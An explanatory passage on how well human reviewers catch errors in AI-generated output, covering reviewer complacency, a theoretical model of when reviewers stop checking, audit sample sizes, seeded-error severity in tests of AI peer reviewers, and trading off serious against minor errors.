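The doctors now catch a much smaller share of errors, but only about half as many errors reach patients, so the switch made patients safer overall. It would have helped much more if the doctors' catch rate had stayed at 80%, because only 12 errors would have reached patients.

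The total also depends on how much the software writes. Naito gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate through better screening but receives three times as many applications, so its harmful approvals rise by 50%.

In Lijo's theoretical model, reviewers stop checking when the errors they would probably find in another minute are no longer worth the time. If they know the system's error rate, they miss the same number of errors per 10,000 outputs however good the system is, until it becomes so reliable that they don't check at all. The hospital's doctors missed 8 errors a month with the old version. If they followed this model, they would also miss 8 of the new version's 10 errors, a catch rate of 20%. The model assumes that a search that has found nothing so far is as likely as before to succeed in the next minute, and Lijo has not tested the model on people.

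Experts could audit approved drafts as an independent check, but the audit would have to be large. If they find no errors in k drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/k. After a clean audit of 1,000 drafts, the rate could still be about 30 errors per 10,000 drafts, three times the new version's rate before any review. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 drafts with no errors found.

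Testers should label each seeded error by how much harm it could do, separately from how hard it is to see, because "severity" can mean either. A wrong drug dose, for example, can be both subtle and deadly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, plants errors at three severity levels, from subtle to blatant, and adds clean copies of the same papers to measure false alarms. Those levels describe how easy an error is to see and aren't comparable between types of error, so a subtle numerical error may be much harder to find than a subtle citation error.

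In the table, more serious errors got through with the new version, although fewer errors got through overall. The difference between 4 and 6 serious errors could easily be chance. If the difference is real, which version is better depends on how much worse a serious error is than a minor one. Lijo suggests reporting the value at which a decision would change, rather than choosing a weight. Here, 25 fewer minor errors and 2 more serious ones got through with the new version, so it is better unless one serious error is worse than 12.5 minor ones.

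A decline can also be real but too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes an analysis that found some test markers' standards had shifted over the years. The combined effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that spanned at least 432 points.
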